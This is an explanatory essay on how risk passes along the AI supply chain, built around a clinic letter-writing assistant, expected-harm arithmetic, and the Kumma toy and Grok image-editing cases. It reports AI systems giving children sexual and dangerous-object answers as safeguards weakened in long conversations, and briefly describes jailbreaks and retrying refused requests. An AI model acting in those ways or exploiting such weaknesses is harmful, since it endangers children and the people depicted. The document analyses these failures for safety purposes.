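# How Risk Passes Along the AI Value Chain, from Foundation Models to Particular Uses

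## Who makes up the AI value chain, and what passes along it?

The AI value chain, often called the AI supply chain, is the network of organisations that contribute to making, adapting, supplying and using an AI product. Most current products are built around a foundation model, which its developer has trained on broad data so that it can serve many tasks. The term in European Union law is general-purpose AI model. Few organisations have the data, computing power and expertise to train one, so most businesses and public bodies rent or download a model and add their own instructions, documents and software. The product that reaches a user is therefore the work of several organisations, and a fault in it may come from any one of them or from the way their contributions fit together.

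### From developer to patient

An AI letter-writing assistant in a clinic records a doctor's conversation with a patient and shortly afterwards produces a draft letter to a specialist. Clinics in England already use such products, called ambient scribes. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, they transcribe conversations, summarise them and draft patient and referral letters, and some also attach clinical codes or fill in the health record.

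If we leave aside chipmakers and the firms that label training data, the chain begins with the developer of the language model. It controls training and pre-release testing, and sets the terms on which others may use the model. How much the developer can see of the clinic depends on how the clinic gets the model.

The model often gets there through a cloud host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. Microsoft does not pass its customers' prompts (the text that goes into a model) or the model's outputs to OpenAI or the other developers whose models it hosts in this way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot access. For certain models, however, AWS requires a setting that lets it keep customers' data and share them with the developer, so whether the developer sees a letter from the clinic can depend on a setting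 in someone else's account.

As the host, Microsoft sees more. It filters prompts and outputs as they pass through and runs automated checks for abuse, and its staff may review a sample of flagged text unless the customer has approval for a different arrangement. Microsoft designed these checks to catch harmful content and breaches of its terms, not factual errors such as the wrong dose in a polite letter.

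The integrator builds the assistant. It picks the model, writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message), designs the letter templates and connects the assistant to the patient record. It also adds guardrails, which are filters or rules that block or change inputs or outputs. It can test the whole product, but it usually knows little about how the developer trained the model.

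The clinic chooses the product, decides who may use it and trains them. NHS England asks it to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and monitor the product with data that it collects independently of the manufacturer. Unlike anyone upstream, the clinic can see the patient, the rest of the record and the mistakes that staff report. But it cannot look inside the model, and NHS England warns that the "black-box nature of third-party AI-enabled products" makes even a privacy assessment difficult.

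Doctors and nurses have to review and approve each letter before it goes out. They need to catch errors such as gaps, misheard terms and a patient's hypothetical remark recorded as a confirmed diagnosis. Doctors can also cause problems by typing free-text instructions, which may produce something the integrator never meant the product to provide, such as feedback on a practitioner's performance.

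Patients have the least control of anyone in the chain. Clinics don't need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe in that patient's own care, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), but they must be open about it. In practice, this means explaining beforehand what the scribe records, what it will produce and who will use the result, so that the patient can object. If a letter contains a symptom that the patient never mentioned and the doctor misses the error, the patient may be the only person left who could notice it.

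### The roles and their legal names

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The organisation that receives those inputs is downstream. The terms are relative, so the integrator is downstream of the developer but upstream of the clinic.

The model is the trained component of an AI system. The system is the whole working product, which also includes instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface. English clinics fall outside EU law, but the definitions in the EU's AI Act fit the same parties. The table matches the parties to the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

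| Plain term | In the example | Term in Article 3 | What the legal term covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The language model that drafts the letter | General-purpose AI model (63) | A model of significant generality that performs many distinct tasks competently and can go into many different systems |
| AI system | The letter-writing assistant | AI system (1) | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings |
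| Developer | The firm that trained the model | Provider (3) | Whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name |
| Integrator | The firm that sells the assistant | Downstream provider (68) | A provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or another firm's |
| Deployer | The clinic | Deployer (4) | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes |

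"Provider" covers both the developer and the integrator, so the word alone is ambiguous. Article 3 has no separate entry for the cloud host or for patients. Patients come under "affected persons", a phrase the article uses but does not define. The integrator also sets the system's "intended purpose", including the context and conditions of use, through its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

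### A network with loops

The first draft of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, assumed a simpler chain in which a provider made a system and a user operated it. The draft did not mention general-purpose models. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, objected that real businesses divide the work in at least seven ways. They defined the AI value chain as the organisational process that takes a single AI system from development into use, and sorted these arrangements by who does which part.

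A company may build a system for itself, or a contractor may build one for a client. A vendor may sell access to a system through a branded application or an API, an interface through which one firm's software sends requests to another's. Some vendors sell code that trains a model on the customer's data, and others sell products that go on learning from their users. A second developer may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data. A firm may also combine systems from several makers into one.

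The clinic's assistant fits more than one of these types. Its maker might reach a language model through an API, combine it with a separate speech-recognition model and fine-tune either of them. Engler and Renda allowed for such mixtures. Their more lasting observation was that in several arrangements between two parties, neither can fully evaluate the system. With software that sets tuition prices for American colleges, for example, the vendor never sees the college's data and the college has little access to the vendor's code. The final Act has entries for general-purpose models and downstream providers, which the proposal lacked.

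In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) started from the older "many hands" problem, in which it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. They argued that cloud services had changed this problem. Vendors used to build other people's components into a finished product, whereas a firm that uses an AI service sends data to a system that somebody else runs and gets an answer back. They therefore looked at the flows of data between actors who each keep control of their own part.

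Such a chain can change from one run to the next, because the output of one service can determine whether the software calls another. The relationship between two firms lasts longer, but the supplier can still update the model, change its terms or withdraw the service.

One firm can also have several roles in the chain. Cen and colleagues point out that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the deployer of its own chatbot. Cobbe and colleagues describe a chain in which one cloud company provides the computers that run another firm's AI service, sells an AI service to a third firm and hosts the finished application. If the clinic's doctor pasted notes into a general chatbot instead of opening the assistant, the developer and the integrator would be the same firm, and the doctor would lose the separate integrator's templates and medical guardrails.

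Models and services pass down the chain towards the clinic, while payments, usage data and complaints pass back up. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a developer that builds another company's voice recognition into a tool for finding lung cancer on X-rays. The developer and its hospital customers both use patients' data to train and run the models. Cen and colleagues, whose map based on public documents links about 9,700 organisations, treat the whole chain as a graph. A path that leaves an organisation and returns to it is a cycle, and each organisation in a cycle is both upstream and downstream of the others. Contracts help determine whether data flows back to complete a cycle. Microsoft, for example, commits not to train foundation models on customers' prompts without permission.

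The shape of the chain matters for risk because a change at one firm can affect another firm it has no dealings with. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented hospital example. One firm's software turns doctors' speech into record entries. Another firm's tool uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech firm releases an update that performs better overall but worse on a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis tool now works from faulty entries, doctors respond less to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the tool. The tool's maker may not know that the speech firm exists, and the speech firm may never learn what effects its update had. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show how often this happens, but each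 step in it is ordinary.

### Risk and its sources

The AI Act defines risk by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Both depend on more than one party. Suppose the assistant puts a wrong dose into one letter in 1,000, and doctors catch nine in ten of these errors. One letter in 10,000 then leaves the clinic with a wrong dose. The error rate depends on the developer and the integrator, the catch rate on the clinic, and the severity on the drug and the patient. If a better model halves the error rate, but doctors trust it more and catch only eight errors in ten, one letter in 10,000 still leaves with a wrong dose. NHS England lists this kind of overreliance among the risks that clinics have to manage.

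It is easier to say where a risk comes from if we separate what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which developers may use to show that they comply with the Act, lists fourteen capabilities, ten propensities, and thirteen affordances and other sources of risk. A capability is something a model can do, such as using software tools. A propensity is a way it tends to behave, such as "hallucinating", or making things up. An affordance is something the surroundings let the model do or reach, such as tools it has access to.

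Tools appear under both capabilities and affordances, but being able to use a tool is different from having access to it. A model may be able to operate record software but have no way to alter a patient's record until the integrator connects it and the clinic grants permission. This access doesn't change the model, so a test of the model alone would give the same score before and after. But an allergy that the model has made up can now go into the patient's record instead of staying in a draft.

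The list of affordances also includes the number of users, the level of human oversight, the vulnerability of the people or places affected, and the use of a model for unsuitable work. Much of this describes the deployment context, meaning the task, users, affected people, checks and stakes of one particular use. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale risk from the most capable models. One clinic's bad letter is far below that scale, but the distinctions are still useful for analysing it. Even for models with systemic risk, Samwald and colleagues want developers to consider the system architecture and surrounding software, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

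### The view from either end

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see along the chain. Firms generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn. A developer may know little about the many ways customers use its model, while customers typically have no access to the model itself and often lack information about its training and testing. Since a risk assessment requires knowledge of both the model and its uses, Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can make a reliable one, and that regulation through risk management is arguably the wrong approach here.

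That goes further than the argument needs to, because firms can share information. Engler and Renda expected contracts to make firms share earlier assessments and cooperate on new ones. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out limits to sharing. Sometimes one member of the chain knows of a risk and does not disclose it, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. Sometimes the member that created the risk is unaware of it, or the risk arises only from the interaction of several members' technologies and does not appear until somebody uses the product. Better disclosure would help when a member is withholding information, but it cannot reveal a risk that nobody has yet observed. Finding such a risk requires assessments at more than one point in the chain, because an assessment of the model upstream can miss harm downstream, and an assessment in the clinic can miss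 problems with the model.

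## How does a general capability become a harm in one particular setting?

A model's capability or fault leads to harm only through a sequence of six steps. The model has the capability or fault, a product gives people access to it, and somebody puts that product to a particular use. The use exposes certain people, a check on the output is missing or fails, and harm follows. Different organisations usually control different steps, so each can prevent harm at some steps but not others.

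The wrong dose in a clinic letter is a malfunction that begins in the language model. An assistant built on the model gives doctors access to it, and one doctor uses the assistant to draft a patient's referral. The error harms the patient only if the doctor and the specialist both miss it and the patient takes the dose.

In misuse, a person uses a correctly working model for a harmful purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into opening a link or an attachment. The capability involved is writing a persuasive email to a particular person from public information about them. Language models did this in their own small tests, and any general chatbot gives access to it. A fraudster asks for a note about an urgent project deadline and sends it to a list of employees. The remaining checks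 are the employer's email scanner, its list of known malicious web addresses and the employees' own suspicion. The harm occurs when all of these fail and an employee types a password into a fake page.

Checks work differently against misuse than against accidental errors. A fraudster whose first request fails can reword it or try another model, whereas a wrong dose does not adapt to get past a doctor's review. If a model refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. A refusal rate measured on single requests is therefore of little use for assessing misuse unless we also know how often people can try and whether anyone notices.

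### Expected harms

For malfunctions, the steps of the pathway turn into a multiplication:

expected harms = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × chance that an uncaught error does harm

If three products each use the same model 10,000 times a month, and the model makes an error in 0.5% of uses, each product has 50 errors a month. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

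| Setting | Errors a month | Share caught | Errors not caught | Chance that an uncaught error does harm | Expected harms a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | 50 | 50% | 25 | 0.1% | 0.025 |
| Clinic letters that a doctor reviews | 50 | 90% | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Medical advice that nobody reviews | 50 | 0% | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |

On average over the long run, the meeting notes would do harm about once every 40 months, the letters once every four months and the advice five times every two months. All three products use the same model, yet their rates of harm differ by up to a factor of 100. The letters do harm more often than the meeting notes, even though doctors catch far more of the errors in them, because an error that reaches a patient is 50 times as likely to do harm as one that reaches a colleague.

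The error rate, held fixed so far, would in practice vary between settings, because the model receives different material in each and users affect its output by what they ask and what they leave out. If the integrator's templates keep the clinic letters to a narrow format and the error rate falls to 0.2%, the letters produce 20 errors a month, of which doctors miss two, and the expected harms fall to 0.1. If patients asking for advice also describe their symptoms badly and the error rate there rises to 2%, the advice produces 200 errors and 10 expected harms a month. The gap between the meeting notes and the medical advice then grows from 100-fold to 400-fold, and a developer that reports only a single error rate of 0.5% has not given either company the information it needs.

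Each factor also has to be estimated from the errors that reach that step, because an average taken from elsewhere can mislead badly. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors in the clinic letters are obvious, such as a garbled sentence, and each has a 1% chance of doing harm if it gets through. The other 10 are subtle, such as a believable wrong dose, and each has a 21% chance. The average across all 50 is 5%, the same as in the table. But doctors will mostly catch the obvious errors. If they catch all 40 of those and five of the subtle ones, they have still caught 90%, and the five that remain are all subtle. The expected harms are then 5 × 21%, or 1.05 a month, more than four times the figure in the table. A clinic that counts only the share of errors caught would not see this increase.

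The formula counts harms without weighting them by severity, so a missed appointment and a fatal overdose each count as one. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) deals with this by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the severity of its consequences. It starts from three requests that an office assistant might get: rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's current returns policy, and decide whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. If the first goes wrong, somebody has to rewrite a sentence, but if the third does, the company may have acted without authority. A single accuracy score would treat these two errors as equal.

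Abbas and colleagues take the value of the work a system does correctly and subtract the expected costs of failure and the costs of running the model, retrying and paying people to review its output. They include errors that can be priced, such as a mistaken refund, but deliberately leave out harms that have no defensible price, such as a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data. For those, they set a maximum probability, and a system that exceeds it is unacceptable however much useful work it does. This changes what a company would build. In high-volume customer support, they would let an assistant draft an explanation of a refund but require a separate check before anyone issues the refund. They would have an offline assistant for clinicians decline to answer far more readily and pass difficult cases to a person.

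This treatment of severe harm is better than a simple count, but it needs numbers that are hard to get. A clinic that handles 10,000 letters a month would struggle to check whether it meets a maximum probability of one in a million, since it could go for years without seeing a single case.

### Is safety a property of the model?

If the same model can be tolerable in one product and dangerous in another, assessing the model alone leaves out much of the risk. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) propose assessing a model together with the way the application builds its prompts, the data it can reach, the tools it can use, the authority it has and the people who oversee it. Most of these map onto the formula. Prompts and data affect the error rate, oversight affects the share of errors caught, and tools and authority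 affect how much harm an uncaught error can do.

Natanzi and Tang give an example from security. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. One that works nearly every time against an isolated chatbot may matter less than a rarer attack on an office assistant that can read private documents and send email. They think that access to tools and authority often predicts risk better than model size does, though they base this judgement on a survey of attacks and have not measured it. They also list five things that a risk score should reflect, including how exposed the system is and whether anyone could reconstruct an incident afterwards, but they don't say how to combine them.

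Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model is meaningful only once a context is specified. Whether an output is harmful often depends on how someone later uses it, and the model has no access to that information. A phishing email, for example, can have the text of an ordinary email, because the malicious part is the page it links to, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model. To refuse phishing emails reliably, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Homework raises the same problem without criminal intent, because the model cannot determine whether an essay question is an assignment.

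Even a perfectly accurate model could be used to mislead people. Someone running a disinformation campaign could ask it to summarise real news stories, then add misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Companies that host models can also look for misuse afterwards, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from the same account. The essay recommends keeping red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, but using it as an early warning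 of what attackers will soon be able to do. It also prefers that outsiders lead this testing, because a developer has a reason not to look for misuse it cannot prevent. If it finds any, it has to release the model knowing about it.

People often apply the slogan more broadly than the essay does. The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It excludes overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice from its scope and accepts that studying models makes sense there. The formula supports this. If everything else stays the same, halving a model's error rate halves the expected harms in every product that uses it, and only the developer can do that for all of them at once.

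Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. They disagreed partly because O'Keefe was asking where it makes sense to act, while Narayanan and Kapoor were mostly asking where there is enough information to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor had also allowed for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them in any setting.

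A harder case is a capability that would be dangerous in almost any setting, such as guiding a novice through the production of a deadly pathogen. The setting still matters, since the novice needs a laboratory and materials. But a developer with thousands of business customers cannot rely on every one of them to install the right filter. Because a single failure could kill many people, the risk is serious even if misuse of any one product is unlikely.

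Narayanan and Kapoor gave two answers to the concern that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first was that the information is already on the internet, and the difficult parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. That claim was about how much help the models of early 2024 added, so a developer has to check it again for each more capable model. The second answer, which has held up better, was that most questions a would-be attacker asks are ordinary questions about biology, so a model that gave attackers no help would have to refuse bioengineering questions in general.

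Whether the model itself should refuse depends on how much legitimate use a refusal would block and how bad it would be if one deployer failed to add its own protection. Refusing to write emails would block almost everything useful, and the harm from a single failure is usually limited. Refusing to produce sexual images of children blocks no legitimate use. Refusing to help with pathogens would obstruct some real research, but the possible harm is so large that protection in the model is reasonable even if it is crude. The claim that safety is "not a model property" therefore fits phishing and homework but is a poor guide to the most extreme risks.

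### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested it for the report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. By default Kumma ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, though its owner could choose other models through a web page.

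With the default model, the bear answered questions about where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it often added that the child should ask an adult. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. Its responses were much worse in conversations that lasted between ten minutes and an hour. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear explained several sexual practices and asked which one sounded most fun. In other long conversations, it introduced explicit subjects the researchers had not raised, including role play between teachers and students.

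The bear gave its most detailed answer about how to light a match while running a model from Mistral, a French developer, rather than one from OpenAI. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) mentioned advice about matches when explaining why OpenAI acted, but did not distinguish between the two models. Both developers' models produced unsuitable answers in the same bear, which suggests that the bear lacked safeguards of its own, although the researchers did not set out to compare models.

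The other two toys support the same conclusion, but the comparison is suggestive at best because Murray and colleagues could not establish exactly which models these toys used. One was a stuffed rocket from Curio, whose privacy terms list OpenAI among the firms that may receive a child's data. It refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept clear limits even in long conversations. The other, a small robot called Miko 3, usually retained nothing from one request to the next, so its conversations were duller but had little chance to drift. However, it did say where to find matches when the researchers had set the user's age to five.

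A toy could also do well in one set of tests and still be unsafe. Klein (2026) reported in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* that Miko 3 told a later tester posing as a child that a roof or a window was a good place to jump from. That test was part of an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, which judged 27% of the answers it collected from AI toys to be inappropriate for children. The percentage depends on what the testers asked, so it should not be used in the formula as the error rate of ordinary play.

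The Kumma case fits the pathway well up to the last step, harm itself. The model could discuss adult subjects, and its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. OpenAI's interface and FoloToy's bear gave access to it. The use was open-ended conversation, the people exposed were young children, and the toymaker's guardrails failed. But the testers were adults, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. They found a working route to harm but did not report that any child had been harmed.

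OpenAI could have foreseen the general problem. In August 2025, three months before the toy report, it said publicly that its safeguards could "sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It did not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot, but it let other firms put its models into toys on condition that they kept minors safe. It may not have known how this particular bear behaved, but it only needed to know that a customer was making a toy for long conversations with small children to foresee the risk.

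FoloToy knew less about the model, but it needed to know very little. It knew who would be talking to the bear and could have tested it with a half-hour conversation. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, said the researchers had used very basic prompts and no sophisticated hacking, according to The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025). Of all the parties, FoloToy was in the best position to find this fault before sale. Parents were in the worst position, because the bear came with no stated age range or age setting, and a parent who tried it for five minutes would probably have stopped before the conversation became inappropriate.

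Within days of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time and changed it after an internal safety audit (Combs, 2025). By mid-December Kumma was back on sale. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) reported that the consumer group had tested the bear again and that it no longer gave the answers about lighting matches and kink. So the toymaker could fairly quickly fix at least the failures that others had pointed out.

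The suspension itself is harder to assess. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* described the group's next investigation, in March 2026. FoloToy was claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said that the toymaker still had no access. Nobody outside the two companies could tell whether FoloToy's claim was false or the company had opened an account under another name.

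The group also tried signing up as a developer with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether it was meant for minors. An AI company that never asks what its customers are making is choosing to ignore the third step of the pathway. On three of the platforms, the researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, each time in less than 15 minutes. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but the researchers found at least five toys on sale that were marketed as using them.

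In November 2026, a year after the first report, the consumer group found the same problem in other toys. Two of the seven it tested gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One was a $120 panda that listed ten places to look for knives. As with Kumma, the filters became less reliable as conversations went on. By then the weakness was publicly known, and any toymaker could have tested for it.

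Some of the makers are hard to trace. The BBC tested a soft toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message meant for someone at risk of self-harm. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reported that nobody could discover who made it. When the integrator can't be traced, the shop becomes one of the few remaining points of control in the chain. In December 2026 Amazon began removing many AI toys and introduced safety checks for those that claim to be suitable for children. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compared the screening to the kind Amazon might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets.

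### Grok's image editing on X

A general capability can become a harm even without the distance that separated OpenAI, FoloToy and the child's bedroom in the Kumma case. In the Grok case, xAI developed the Grok models, built the Grok chatbot and owned X, the social network where the chatbot replies to posts. (Curio's rocket, also sold as Grok, is unrelated to xAI.) Around the start of 2026, users of X began replying to other people's photographs, asking Grok to show the people in them in bikinis or with less clothing. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly in the same threads. Many of the targets were women, and some were children.

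Grok could edit photographs realistically, a capability with many harmless uses. The product made it available in a reply box under almost any picture on the network. This exposed people who had never used Grok and had agreed to nothing beyond posting a photograph. In the formula's terms, there was no reviewer between the output and the public, and the chance that an uncaught failure would do harm was close to one, because publishing the edited picture was itself the harm. Kumma's answers, by contrast, could do harm only if a child heard them and either acted on them or was upset by them.

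In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their argument, then changed their minds after a reader objected. A picture does not show whether the person in it has consented, so a model can refuse these requests reliably only by refusing all intimate images. Many developers accept that loss, they noted, because a ban on nudes gives up far less than a ban on emails would. They also reported that openly released models substantially increased the risk of such images compared with existing tools. By late 2025, an image developer with ordinary foresight could have expected people to try to make them.

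xAI also had information that a model does not. As the owner of X, it could see whether the account asking for an edit was the one that had posted the photograph. This would not prove consent, since people post pictures of their friends, but it would have separated many requests to edit one's own picture from requests to undress a stranger. The company could also have kept the edited images out of public threads, or tested the feature with the requests that users of a large social network were likely to make.

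In January 2026, after widespread protests, X let only paying subscribers edit images through Grok's replies. That reduced the number of users, the first factor in the formula, but left the rest of the pathway in place for anyone who paid. Within about a week, X announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including edits by subscribers. X did not need a new model from a supplier or a filter installed by a customer, and it could have applied the same block before the feature went live.

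## What do instructions, documents, tools and filters add to a model's risk?

An integrator can change the product's risk without changing the language model. The instructions, documents, tools and filters it adds can raise or lower most of the factors in the formula for expected harms.

### The cascade

When several added parts work together, the output of one becomes the input of the next. Neumann and Singh (2026) call this a cascade in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. One part can amplify, weaken or cancel the effect of another, so the product may behave in a way that nobody would expect from any single part. Neumann and Singh distinguish five kinds of transformation, which the table applies to the clinic's assistant.

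| Transformation | What it does | Example in the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | A search that fetches the patient's earlier letters |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes what it reads | A system prompt that asks for short, formal letters |
| End-user contextual | Brings in information about the individual user | A doctor's saved preferences |
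| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses content | A filter that blocks treatment advice |
| Presentational | Changes the format | A template with fixed headings for medicines and allergies |

Fine-tuning also counts as a behavioural change, but an integrator can make all five kinds of change without it. The parts may interact in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a template with a compulsory heading for allergies works well when the search finds an allergy record, but if the search finds nothing, the empty heading may lead the model to invent an allergy.

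Neumann and Singh give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that a company provides for its employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A company database supplies the employee's recent messages, which are about project deadlines and working late at night. An outside AI service checks whether this amounts to a mental-health crisis and answers yes. As a result, a crisis plan goes to the server that runs the chatbot, which passes the plan and the messages to a language model. The model writes a therapeutic reply suited to a person in crisis. By the end, the company has a formal report on a high-priority case, although the employee only mentioned a moment of stress.

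Each part is reasonable. "Overwhelmed" is ambiguous, so it makes sense to look for context. A crisis detector should lean towards caution, because a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. The language model responds suitably to the plan it receives. But the detector has turned an uncertain reading into a definite yes, and later parts cannot recover that uncertainty.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 messages a month, 100 of them from people in a real crisis. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If the work messages from the database push the false-alarm rate up to 5%, there are 495 false alarms, and about 85% of the formal reports concern people who are not in crisis. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this problem. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the needless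 reports but, as Neumann and Singh point out, would often fail to identify which part caused them.

A cascade can also reduce harm. If a nurse called each employee before anyone filed a report, most of those 495 reports would not be filed.

### Explanations that pass through several firms

An employee who asks why the company filed a report needs an answer that covers several firms' software. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied how accurate such an answer can be when each firm can examine only its own part. In their example, one supplier's software reads the text of a CV, another's extracts the details and a third's predicts the candidate's quality. A hiring tool then uses that prediction to recommend whether to hire the candidate.

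An explanation here is an estimate of how much the final score would change if each fact about the candidate changed slightly. Someone with access to the whole chain could measure this by changing the facts and running the chain hundreds or thousands of times. A firm at the end of the chain may lack that access or be unable to run it that many times, so it multiplies its suppliers' explanations by its own. If an extra year of experience raises the quality score by 2 points, and each of those points raises the hiring score by 3, the extra year adds 6 points to the hiring score. If both firms overestimate by 10%, they get 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high. With five such firms, the result would be 61% too high.

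Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. Hopkins and colleagues therefore proved a limit on the average squared error of the combined explanation. For a straight chain of *d* models, it has this form:

error at the end ≤ *a*^(*d*−1) × error at the start + *b* × (1 + *a* + … + *a*^(*d*−2))

The constants *a* and *b* depend on how noisy the firms' estimates are and how strongly the models react to their inputs. If *a* is 2, a chain of five models can multiply the starting error by up to 16, and the second term adds more. The proof assumes, among other things, that each firm's errors are random and independent of those further up the chain.

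Hopkins and colleagues then simulated chains of small neural networks, varying the number of steps and of suppliers feeding each step. In each of 50 trials, they explained 100 outputs twice, once with access to the whole chain and once by combining the suppliers' explanations. The two explanations differed more in chains with more steps and more suppliers per step. A rejected candidate who followed the combined explanation would also have to change more to be accepted than one who followed the explanation from the whole chain.

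The simulation used tiny networks and artificial data, so we can't use it to estimate how wrong the explanations of a real hiring tool would be. But it shows that a regulator can't require every firm to explain its own part and expect the combined explanation to be accurate. Either the chain has to be short, or each supplier's explanation has to be more precise than it would need to be on its own.

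### System prompts

The developer, the integrator and sometimes the user can all add standing instructions, and usually none of them sees the full set. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which layer contains a piece of information. They compared six commercial models from 2024, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told each model who it was talking to, using 50 descriptions based on race, religion, politics, health, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. They put the description either in the system prompt, where an integrator might put it, or in the user's message.

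In one experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each audience, and separate software scored how negative the text was. For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores across audiences. The average gap was larger with the system prompt in five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. The measure uses only the two most extreme audiences for each group, so it gives little information about a typical audience.

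When the system prompt described the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain a status quo that exploits workers. When it described the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lack courage. When users instead described themselves as socialists or nationalists in their own messages, the model gave both much the same neutral account of centrists.

In the other experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios. In one scenario, the cases were patients waiting for an organ transplant. The added information described the person asking, not the cases being ranked, so it should have made no difference. The researchers measured changes in the ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Four cases form six pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and leaves five unchanged,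 so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Gemini 1.5 Pro made such a swap in the transplant scenario when the information that the user was Black appeared in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. It also switched to an imitation of African American speech.

In five of the six models, the system prompt moved the rankings further from those made without any audience than the user's message did. But when the prompts only hinted at the user's identity through tastes and habits, the larger models changed their rankings more in response to the user's message.

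The prompts differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only named the group. Some of the effect may therefore come from the extra instruction, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of position. The result still matters for an integrator, because adding a line like this is an easy way to make a product suit its audience. Here the line changed how the models described other people and ranked their needs, and a user would not have seen it.

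### Retrieved documents

Integrators add retrieval mainly to make answers more accurate. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested its effect on five models that anyone can download. Without documents, the models answered fewer than 10% of a set of harmless questions correctly. With the right evidence, they answered between 82% and 92% correctly, but this fell to between 20% and 33% when the researchers mixed in distracting material. For a clinic, much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the search finds the current prescription without also returning many old ones.

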